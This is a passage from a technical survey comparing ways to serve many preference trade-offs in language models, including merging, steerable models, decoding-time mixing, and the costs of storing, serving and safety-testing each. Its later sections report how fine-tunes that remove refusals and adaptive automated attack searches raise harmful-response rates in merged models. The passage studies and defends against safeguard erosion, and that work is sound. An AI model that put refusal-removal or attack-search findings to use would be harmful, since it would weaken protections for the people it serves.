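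These results are compatible with the negative regrets above. The earlier merges spanned the whole range from 0 to 1, while Tsoi and Dönmez's spanned only 0.2. Zhou and colleagues also had a cleaner standard, because in this comparison they used the same reward models to label the training data and to evaluate the results. They tested every run each tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results on a front, so an unlucky final checkpoint would have hurt direct training less than it could in Tsoi and Dönmez's experiment.

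Neither paper tested nearest-model selection, and both compared whole fronts instead of the models that users would receive at each weight. Their results are therefore evidence only against merging single-objective models on this dataset. The evidence on whether merging close neighbours beats serving the nearest model still comes from Tsoi and Dönmez's five targets.

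## Can one steerable model, or mixing at generation time, replace both?

A developer can also avoid a separate training run for each trade-off by training one model that takes the preference weights as an input. This steerable model learns the intermediate trade-offs during training, whereas merging constructs them afterwards. The developer can instead train a model for each objective, keep the models separate, and combine their predictions for each word of a response. Combining predictions requires no further training, but several models have to run for every word.

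### Training parameters to be merged

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, train a steerable model on randomly drawn preference weights. Their method, CLP, repeats three steps:

1. Draw a prompt and a setting of the weights $w$.
2. Set the model to those weights and generate a response.
3. Score the response with the weighted sum of rewards minus the KL penalty, and update the parameters.

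A model can receive the preference weights $w$ through its parameters or its prompt. In the parameter version, the developer keeps one copy of the parameters for each objective and averages the copies with $w$ as the merging coefficients. Rewarded soups uses the same average, but only after training each copy separately. CLP generates from the average during training and multiplies the gradient for each copy by its weight, so with weights of (0.7, 0.3), the first copy gets 0.7 of the gradient and the second gets 0.3. The copies therefore learn to work well when merged.

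In the earlier one-parameter example, where the second of two quadratic rewards is four times as sensitive as the first, the single-reward anchors are at 0 and 1. If a developer instead trains both copies for the best average score over evenly spread weights, the copies end up at 4/11 and 12/11. The table gives the regret of the resulting merges.

| Weight on second reward | Anchors trained separately | Copies trained to be merged |
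|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.066 |
| 0.2 | 0.072 | under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.007 |
| 0.8 | 0.034 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.017 |

Training the copies together makes the merges less accurate at the ends and much more accurate in between.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in news summaries with three rewards. Rewarded soups did better with all the weight on one reward, and CLP did better at mixed weights. Their policies were small, with 220 million parameters in most experiments and 3 billion in the largest. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the summaries, CLP's win rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than rewarded soups'. A version of CLP that uses less memory by copying only the attention layers was 9.5 points ahead. Copying only the final layer saved more memory but made the model much harder to steer.

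The prompt version adds no parameters because it writes the weights into the prompt, but it took longer to train. Wang and colleagues could steer the parameter versions after 10,000 steps, whereas the prompt version needed 60,000 and was still less steerable at 90,000. With 60 million parameters, it gave nearly the same result for every weight. With 770 million, its results were much more spread out, so prompting may work better in larger models.

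### Asking for reward scores in the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Their method, RiC, puts target reward scores in the prompt instead of preference weights:

1. Score every response in an existing dataset with every reward model. Add the scores to the prompt, and fine-tune the model to produce the response from the prompt and scores together. Poor responses are useful here too, because their low scores identify them as poor.
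2. Generate new responses with ambitious target scores, since the original data has few examples near the Pareto front. Score them, discard those that fall below a threshold on every reward, and fine-tune again.
3. When a user chooses preference weights, convert them into target scores and put those in the prompt.

The last step needs a rule for converting each weight into a score to request. The simplest rule converts a weight of 0.8 into a score 80% of the way from the lowest to the highest in the data, but Yang and colleagues say that this usually falls short of the Pareto front. With two objectives, their preferred rule converts any weight of at least 0.5 into the maximum score. It doubles a smaller weight and uses the result as the share of the range, so weights of (0.8, 0.2) become the maximum on the first objective and 40% of the way up the range on the second. Equal weights become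 the maximum on both, and there may be no response that achieves this if the objectives conflict.

Yang and colleagues report that RiC produces a better front than rewarded soups or direct training, with about 10% of the GPU hours of direct training. Later results depend on the task. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, RiC had a lower hypervolume than rewarded soups on harmlessness and helpfulness (6.60 against 8.79), but a higher one on Reddit summaries (1.32 against 0.92). The Bone Soups experiments showed the same reversal. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on existing responses works best when some already do well on both objectives. Lee and colleagues' reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked only 26% of response pairs in the same order, compared with 44% for the summary reward models.

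RiC may also learn the quirks of its reward models. When Lee and colleagues scored the same responses with reward models that no method had used in training, RiC achieved clearly worse trade-offs than the reinforcement learning methods.

### Why average performance can hide poor service

A steerable model has to cover every trade-off with one set of parameters, so improving it for some weights can make it worse for others. Suppose that 10% of the weights are hard to serve and that training could produce either of two models:

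| Model | Score on the easy 90% | Score on the hard 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 |

Training for the best average produces P, although Q is better for the users both models serve worst. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that P has the better average whenever it gains as much on the easy weights as it loses on the hard ones and the hard weights make up less than half of the distribution. The conflict disappears if one model can match direct training at every weight, because that model is best under any distribution.

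Developers usually draw the training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per objective. For two objectives, parameters of (1, 1) make every weight equally likely, so 20% of draws fall between 0.4 and 0.6. That share is 47% with (5, 5) and 13% with (0.5, 0.5). Lee and colleagues tried all three and found that (5, 5) was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed.

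Their own method, MAESTRO, changes the Dirichlet distribution of the weights during training. The prompt describes each objective and states the weights in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". In each round, the training code draws eight settings of the weights, generates a response for each, and compares each response's scores with those of the other seven. It then shifts the distribution towards weights with low scores. This adversarial step focuses training on the weights the model handles worst. PPO then trains the model on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution.

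The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for harmlessness and helpfulness on LLaMA-2-7B, averaged over five seeds. It shows the lowest and highest weighted scores across eleven weights. Lee and colleagues report the lowest score and its gap to the highest, so the highest score in the table is the sum of those two numbers.

| Method | Hypervolume | Average score | Lowest score | Highest score | GPU hours |
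|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 | 20.1 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO did best on every measure except the highest score, where it did worst. On humour and helpfulness, its highest score was again below that of rewarded soups, at 2.19 against 2.35. Scores were highest near the two ends of the range, so users with extreme preferences probably get worse results with MAESTRO, as they did with CLP. The comparison slightly disadvantages Bone Soups, because Lee and colleagues left out its final extrapolation step.

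One cause may be that the adversary selects weights with low scores rather than high regret. In the quadratic example, the copies at 4/11 and 12/11 have their lowest score, −0.226, at a weight of about 0.35, but this is only 0.004 below the best possible score there. At a weight of 0, they score −0.066, while the best possible score is 0. Such an adversary would direct training to weights near 0.35, where there is almost nothing to gain, instead of to 0. Finding the weights with the highest regret would require directly trained models or good estimates of their scores.

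Targeting the preference weights with the worst results didn't always improve those results either. On Reddit summaries, MAESTRO's lowest score was −0.28, about the same as rewarded soups' and below Bone Soups' −0.18.

Lee and colleagues say that MAESTRO matches or exceeds direct training. Training it took about as much compute as one of the eleven direct runs. However, they support the quality claim only with plots of the fronts, while they report scores over five seeds for the other methods. It would be surprising for one model to beat eleven specialist models that each had a similar training budget, unless the specialists were poorly trained or training on many trade-offs helps with each of them.

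Unlike merging and selection, stating the weights in the prompt can let a model handle trade-offs it wasn't trained on. A MAESTRO model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could also trade off humour and helpfulness when only the prompt changed. Its results covered four to five times the range that the same prompts produced in the base model.

But writing weights into the prompt doesn't ensure that they have an effect. Lee and colleagues also reimplemented MO-ODPO, an earlier prompt-based method that trains with DPO. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, its front stayed collapsed even after four epochs. They note that MO-ODPO produced a spread-out front in its original experiments, which used a larger model and full fine-tuning.

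### Multiplying probabilities at generation time

Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, leaves the single-objective models as they are and combines their probabilities for each word. Shi and colleagues derive it from the closed-form optimum in the first section. Training on reward $i$ alone gives

$$\pi_i(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_i(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}=Z_i(x)\,\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

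Substituting this into the optimum for $w$ removes the rewards:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_i}=\;\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

The constants $Z_i(x)$ are the same for every response, so normalizing removes them. The reference model cancels because the weights sum to one. A provider therefore needs only the single-objective models, not the reward models or the reference model. The single-objective models must all be trained with the same $\beta$ and reference model, and each must be optimal for its reward. The same derivation works for anchors trained at mixed weights, if the coefficients are chosen so that the anchors' weights average to the target weights.

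MOD applies the product one token at a time. Suppose a user asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat, and the reply can start with one of three words. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented, and the values in the other columns are calculated from the formula.

| First word | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | MOD at 0.9 on helpfulness | At 0.5 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
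| Yes | 60% | 2% | 51% | 17% | 3% |
| Maybe | 35% | 38% | 42% | 56% | 43% |
| No | 5% | 60% | 8% | 27% | 54% |

At equal weights, for example, the products are $\sqrt{0.60\times0.02}=0.110$, $\sqrt{0.35\times0.38}=0.365$ and $\sqrt{0.05\times0.60}=0.173$, and dividing each by their sum gives the percentages. "Maybe" becomes the most likely answer even though it isn't the most likely under either model. Averaging the probabilities would give "Yes" 31%, but multiplying them gives it only 17% because its probability under the harmlessness model is just 2%.

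As with merging, the step from whole responses to tokens is an approximation. The exact probability of a next token $s$ also depends on what can follow it:

$$\pi_w(s\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_i\pi_i(s\mid x)^{w_i}\times A(s),\qquad A(s)=\sum_{c}\prod_i\pi_i(c\mid x,s)^{w_i}$$

Here $x$ includes the response so far, and the sum runs over every possible continuation $c$. The factor $A(s)$ is 1 if the models give the same probabilities to every continuation, and it falls towards zero as they disagree more. MOD leaves out $A(s)$ because nobody can compute a sum over all continuations.

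Suppose the two models give very similar continuations after "Yes" or "No", with $A=0.9$, but very different ones after "Maybe", with $A=0.2$. At equal weights, the exact probabilities are 30% for "Yes", 22% for "Maybe" and 48% for "No". MOD would choose "Maybe" and then have to combine two models that give different continuations for the rest of the sentence.

Shi and colleagues avoid the normalizing constant by searching for the single response with the highest product. They approximate this search by choosing the best token at each step. This greedy approach can fail for a similar reason, because a promising first token may lead only to continuations that are unlikely under one of the models.

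### How well MOD works

On the Helpful Assistants task, MOD improved the overall reward by 12.8% over parameter merging with three equally weighted objectives, and it also beat merging on each pair of objectives. Compared with direct training, MOD was generally ahead on Reddit summaries, but behind on harmlessness and humour, and slightly behind MODPO on safety data.

In the Bone Soups experiments, however, MOD did only about as well as rewarded soups, so the gain from combining probabilities seems to depend on which anchors are used. MOD still has a practical advantage: unlike merging, it can combine models of different sizes, as long as they have the same tokenizer. Shi and colleagues combined 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter one this way.

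Mixing models at generation time requires a forward pass through each model for every token, so three objectives require three passes, while a merged model requires one. Wang and colleagues found that a similar method, which combines a tuned model with its reference model, took nearly twice as long to generate text as CLP.

They also give an example in which combining probabilities fails. Three responses are possible, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). With equal weights, the third response is best. But without a KL penalty, one model always gives the first response and the other always gives the second, so no combination of them can produce the third.

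The KL penalty fixes this in theory. With $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference model, each single-objective model gives the third response a probability of 7.6%, and MOD correctly raises it to 86%. With a weaker penalty, the formula remains exact but depends on tiny probabilities that training can't get right. At $\beta=0.02$, the first model should give the second response a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$. If training leaves it at one in a million instead, and the second model makes the same error on the first response, each model is still within a millionth of its best possible score. But at equal weights, the probability of the third response under MOD falls from nearly 100% to 0.2%.

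Wang and colleagues' error bound for this kind of mixing reflects the same problem, because it grows with the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the same response and with the inverse square of the smallest probability. MOD is therefore safest when the KL penalty is strong enough that each model still assigns reasonable probability to the others' preferred responses.

### Merging the guide instead of the writer

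*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines merging with control during generation. It extends the same group's Bone Soups and adds value models, which estimate how well a partial response will turn out on one objective. An explicit value model is a separate network trained to make that estimate. An implicit one uses the difference in log-probability between a tuned model and the untuned original.

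The method first uses Bone Soups to merge anchors into a base model for the requested weights, then merges the value models for the different objectives into a single guide. The guide adjusts the base model's token scores during generation. Xie and colleagues make a new base model for each request because the same guide steers some base models better than others.

Without merging, a provider would run every value model and take the weighted average of their estimates, which is an ensemble. If the value models are close together, a single merged model gives almost the same estimate, as with language models. Xie and colleagues report that linear mode connectivity also holds for value models. With merging, the number of networks that run during generation doesn't grow with the number of objectives.

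The method still takes more compute than an ordinary merge, because it requires training value models as well as anchors and running the guide alongside the base model. Xie and colleagues note that earlier methods scored the top $k$ candidate tokens with a reward model at each step, which made generation take nearly $k$ times as much compute.

They report better fronts and closer control than earlier methods, but the guide may help partly by weakening the KL penalty. Suppose the base model is already the exact optimum $\pi_w$, and an implicit guide of strength $\gamma$ adds $\gamma\log(\pi_w/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the log-probability of each response. The result is

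$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{(1+\gamma)\,w\cdot r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is the optimum for the same weights with the smaller penalty $\beta/(1+\gamma)$, so a guide with $\gamma=1$ halves the penalty. The smaller penalty would raise the rewards even if the guide did not improve the balance between objectives. A comparison at equal KL divergence from the reference model would separate the two effects.

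## What does each method cost to store, serve and check?

Besides paying to train each model, a provider has to pay to store it, run it to answer requests and test how it behaves. Kim and colleagues list hosting, governance and safety assurance among the costs of offering many models. They also cite a statement by Anthropic that the cost and complexity of maintaining its models grow roughly in proportion to their number.

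### Sixty-six trade-offs on one base model

With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 trade-offs. Suppose the base model is a LLaMA-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters in 32 layers of width 4,096 and takes up 13.5 GB at two bytes per parameter. In their reuse experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez put rank-64 adapters on four attention matrices in every layer. Each matrix needs a $B$ and an $A$ with $64\times4{,}096$ numbers apiece, so one adapter has

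$$2\times64\times4{,}096\times4\times32\approx67.1\text{ million parameters}$$

That is 134 MB, or 1% of the base model. The other experiments used rank 16 on two matrices per layer, which gives 8.4 million parameters, or 17 MB.

Suppose the developer trains an anchor at each of the 21 settings with a spacing of 0.2, both for merging neighbours and for nearest-model selection. Each of the other 45 trade-offs lies exactly halfway between two anchors. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is halfway between (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Each merge is then an equal average of two anchors, the only kind that Tsoi and Dönmez tested.

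| Method | Training runs | Adapters to store | Passes per token | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 66 | 8.9 GB | 1 | 66 models |
| Nearest-model selection | 21 | 2.8 GB | 1 | 21 models |
| Merging neighbours | 21 | 2.8 GB | 1 | 21 anchors and 45 merges |
| Merging single-reward anchors | 3 | 0.4 GB | 1 | 3 anchors and 63 merges |
| One model with the weights in its prompt | 1, possibly longer | 0.13 GB | 1 | 1 model at 66 settings |
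| Mixing at generation time (MOD) | 3 | 0.4 GB | 3 | 3 models in 66 mixtures |

MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours per run on the safety task. At that rate, 66 runs take 264 GPU hours, 21 take 84 and three take 12. Selection could store fewer than 21 models, since PALM's portfolios had at most six, but PALM trains more models than it keeps.

Storage hardly matters if every model is stored as an adapter. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that the total is then one base model plus the adapters. Even direct training therefore needs only about 22 GB, compared with about 890 GB for 66 full copies of the model.

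Direct training can also take fewer GPU hours, because adapters that share a frozen base can train at the same time. *ALTO* (2026) describes a system that runs the data for several adapters through the base model together and groups their small matrix multiplications, which would otherwise leave much of the GPU idle. The same technique speeds up training the anchors, but it saves the most GPU hours for direct training, which requires the most runs.

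### Running many adapters at once

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the whole base model from its memory. Serving systems therefore process requests in batches, so that one read produces a token for every request in the batch. Requests for different adapters can share this step, because for adapter $k$ and input $x$ (again leaving out the scaling constant)

$$(W_0+B_kA_k)\,x=W_0x+B_k(A_kx)$$

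The product $W_0x$ takes most of the computation and uses the same matrix for every user. Only the small second term depends on the adapter. These small terms can't be computed in one ordinary batched multiplication, so serving systems use special GPU code for them.

In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) built a system that keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs. They compared it with a system that merges each adapter into its own copy of the base model and one that serves a single adapter at a time, switching adapters between batches. The table gives requests per second for Llama-7B with adapters of rank 8 to 64 on one 80-gigabyte A100 GPU.

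| Adapters | S-LoRA | Separate merged copies | One adapter at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.48 | 2.04 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 7.29 | out of memory | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | out of memory | not tested |
| 2,000 | 6.71 | out of memory | not tested |

Going from 5 adapters to 100 reduced throughput by less than 3%, so serving 66 directly trained adapters should give about the same throughput as serving 21 anchors. Throughput barely changes because the number of adapters in use at once depends on the batch size, not the number stored. With only one adapter, merging it into the base model was faster than keeping it separate because merging removes the adapter's separate computation. With more than two, switching between adapters took more time than merging saved.

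*LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public web application that used shared serving to run 25 fine-tuned Mistral-7B models for thousands of users on one A100. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that low-rank adapters slow down when they share a batch with higher-rank ones. Anchors trained with the same settings avoid this slowdown, but an exact merge of two rank-64 anchors can have rank 128.

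### A fresh merge for each request

Averaging three adapters takes about 200 million multiplications, far fewer than the nearly 7 billion needed to generate a single token. But merging creates a different adapter for each user with different weights. A batch of fifty requests with different weights needs 6.7 GB of adapters, whereas a fixed set of 21 adapters never needs more than 2.8 GB.

The extra adapters take up GPU memory that could otherwise hold the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for each earlier token of a conversation. For this model the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, so 6.7 GB would hold nearly 13,000 tokens. MOD also needs extra memory because it keeps a separate cache for each of its three models. If the provider folds each merge into the base model instead, fifty requests need fifty copies of the whole model and can't share any computation.

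Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that merging for every query takes increasing amounts of compute as objectives multiply and weights get finer, even with low-rank adapters. Their method, MO-ODPO, rounds the weights in its prompts to one decimal place. A provider that rounds merging weights the same way needs only 66 merges. It can prepare them in advance, store them in 8.9 GB if each keeps rank 64, and serve them exactly like 66 directly trained adapters.

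Fresh merges of single-reward anchors can also share a batch if the provider averages the products $B_iA_i$ and not the stored matrices. The merged update is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\lambda_iB_i(A_ix)$$

All users then share the same three pairs of matrices, and only the coefficients $\lambda_i$ differ. The serving system computes each short vector $A_ix$, multiplies it by that user's $\lambda_i$ and passes it to the second matrix in the pair, without building a merged adapter. The adapter computation triples, from about 1% of the base model's to 3%. This approach needs software that supports separate coefficients for each request, and it doesn't work for methods such as TIES, which change the parameters in other ways before adding them. Where it works, the extra computation is little reason to avoid a continuous range of merges.

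### What a change to one model affects

Developers can test each model in a fixed set. Merging defines a model for every $\lambda$, and nobody will evaluate most of them. Steerable models and MOD have the same problem, because a new setting can produce new behaviour even when the stored parameters stay the same.

Testing takes a good deal of compute. Tsoi and Dönmez used about 985 GPU hours for training and 267 to generate and score responses. Their prompts included some adversarial ones, but they didn't search for prompts that would break each model's safeguards, which would have taken more compute.

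Reuse can also increase the testing needed after an update. If a developer retrains one directly trained model, only that model needs new tests. Retraining one of three single-reward anchors changes the 55 of 66 settings that give it any weight. With 21 anchors, retraining one in the interior of the grid changes seven settings (the anchor itself and six merges). Retraining a steerable model can change all 66.

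### Does merging preserve refusals?

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence for preference merging in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* They used DPO to train a separate model on each of five kinds of preference data, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations. They compared merges of the five models with models trained on a mixture of the data. The table gives scores on Salad-Bench, a safety benchmark, followed by OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals. Higher is better on both.

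| Model | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2, 27.0 | 78.1, 74.7 |
| Harmlessness data only | 92.4, 27.9 | 85.4, 69.5 |
| Rewarded soups | 90.9, 50.1 | 81.4, 72.5 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1, 50.1 | 81.9, 75.3 |
| DELLA-TIES merge | 88.0, 70.0 | 82.0, 84.3 |

Rewarded soups came within about one point of the best data mixture on safety for both models, but on Mistral it kept less than half of the harmlessness model's safety gain. DELLA-TIES, which drops some parameter changes at random and resolves sign conflicts, had the best OR-Bench score and the worst safety score of any merge on Llama. A merge can therefore lose some safety while its average over all goals improves. These scores are averages over benchmark prompts, so they don't show whether each merge failed on the same prompts as its anchors.

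Merging can also preserve refusals while destroying the ability to grade harm. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, one to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale and one to refuse adversarial prompts. They then merged the two with equal weights, using four different methods. The merged models refused 81% to 85% of adversarial prompts, compared with 88% for the refusal model, but accuracy at grading harm fell from 77% to at most 12.9%.

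Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the refusal training, which changed the parameters in every layer four to five times as much as the grading training did and so dominated the merge. When they retrained the refusal model on as little data as the grading model, a plain average of the two still reached only 10.5% accuracy on grading, and its refusal rate fell to 59%. The low accuracy may partly reflect the format of the answers, since random guessing among four levels would score 25% and the original Gemma scored 0.3%. The two skills also differ far more than two anchors trained at neighbouring preference weights do, so the result is mainly a warning about merging models from very different training runs.

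The effect of merging also depends on the base model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges, covering every combination of three base models, two added fine-tunes, four merging methods and five coefficients. One fine-tune taught mathematics and the other removed refusals. They tested each merged model on 400 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if two classifiers agreed that it was.

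| Base model | Harmful responses before merging | With mathematics | With refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

The Mistral row gives one range for both fine-tunes because their results were almost the same. Even harmless mathematics training made Mistral less safe. Ma and colleagues traced most of the improvement on Qwen and Llama to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text, so it isn't a real safety benefit. The four merging methods gave nearly the same results.

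Ma and colleagues then tested some of the models with an automated search that adapts its prompts to the model under attack. The mathematics merges of Qwen had given harmful responses to 10% to 24% of the fixed prompts in this smaller test, and the search raised that to between 28% and 38%. The Llama merges stayed at or below 12%. The two families had looked similarly safe on fixed prompts, so a provider who tested only with those would have missed Qwen's weakness. The unmerged Qwen model went from 24% to 48% under the same search, so merging didn't create the weakness.

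Merging can also restore safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers after fine-tuning. With this method, a Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned for mathematics gave fewer harmful responses than the original model, and its accuracy improved slightly.

### Can a provider test parameters instead of responses?

Inspecting parameters would take much less work than testing every merge. Ma and colleagues propose a screen that compares a fine-tune's parameter changes with those of a model whose refusals were deliberately removed. When they deleted the strongest such direction from Qwen, harmful responses rose from 20% to 64%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 80% to 79%. The screen could therefore detect an anchor that had lost its refusals in the same way.

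The screen from Ma and colleagues can't certify a merge as safe. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) examined five Llama and Qwen models and found no region of the parameters that affected safety alone. Changes along the supposed safety directions amplified both useful and harmful behaviour. Ma and colleagues recommend their screen for deciding which models to attack first, not as a replacement for attacking them.

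### Sampling the merged range

A provider can avoid serving untested merges by sampling merges across the range of trade-offs, testing each one and serving only those that pass. Merging still requires less training than training each model directly, but the provider can no longer offer every trade-off in the range, and checking 66 merges takes as much work as checking 66 directly trained models.

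If behaviour changes gradually, the provider could test fewer points and serve the untested merges in between. *MI-Distillation* (2026) found that interpolations between an instruction model and a reasoning model produced similar chains of reasoning at nearby coefficients. In Ma and colleagues' tests on Qwen and Llama, harmful responses rose steadily with the coefficient of the fine-tune that removed refusals. But on the Beaver task, Kong and colleagues' merges switched from cautious to permissive between weights of 0.3 and 0.6.

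*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues theoretically that an interpolated model's loss is at most slightly above that of its worse endpoint. The argument assumes linear mode connectivity and limits only average loss, so the model could still give a dangerous answer to a few prompts.

Testing the anchors alone is not enough either. In the address example, the equal merge usually gave the office address, though neither anchor often did. That answer was a good compromise, but merging could also produce a bad answer this way. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that nominally refuse a harmful request and then discuss at length what people typically do in that situation. A test that only counts refusals could pass that response.

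A bad compromise can also appear between two tested merges. Suppose the logits for one prompt are $200(0.45-\lambda)$ for a full answer, $200(\lambda-0.45)$ for a refusal and 2 for a refusal that leaks details. These logits are invented, but rewards of about 1 with a KL coefficient of 0.01 would give logits of this size. The leaking refusal appears about once in 3,000 responses at $\lambda=0.4$ and $\lambda=0.5$, but 79% of the time at $\lambda=0.45$. Serving only tested merges removes this particular risk.

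Testing can miss a merged model's failures. If a model gives a harmful response to one prompt in 200, a test of 400 prompts has a 13% chance of finding none. Small increases in harmful responses are also hard to detect. A provider that compares independent samples needs about 980 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 22%. For 66 merges, that is about 65,000 responses. The classifiers also make errors. Ma and colleagues' two-classifier rule agreed with human labels on 84 of 100 responses.

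Adaptive attacks are even harder to run on every merge, because the search has to start again for each model. Ma and colleagues ran them on only some of their merges, with 50 harmful requests each.
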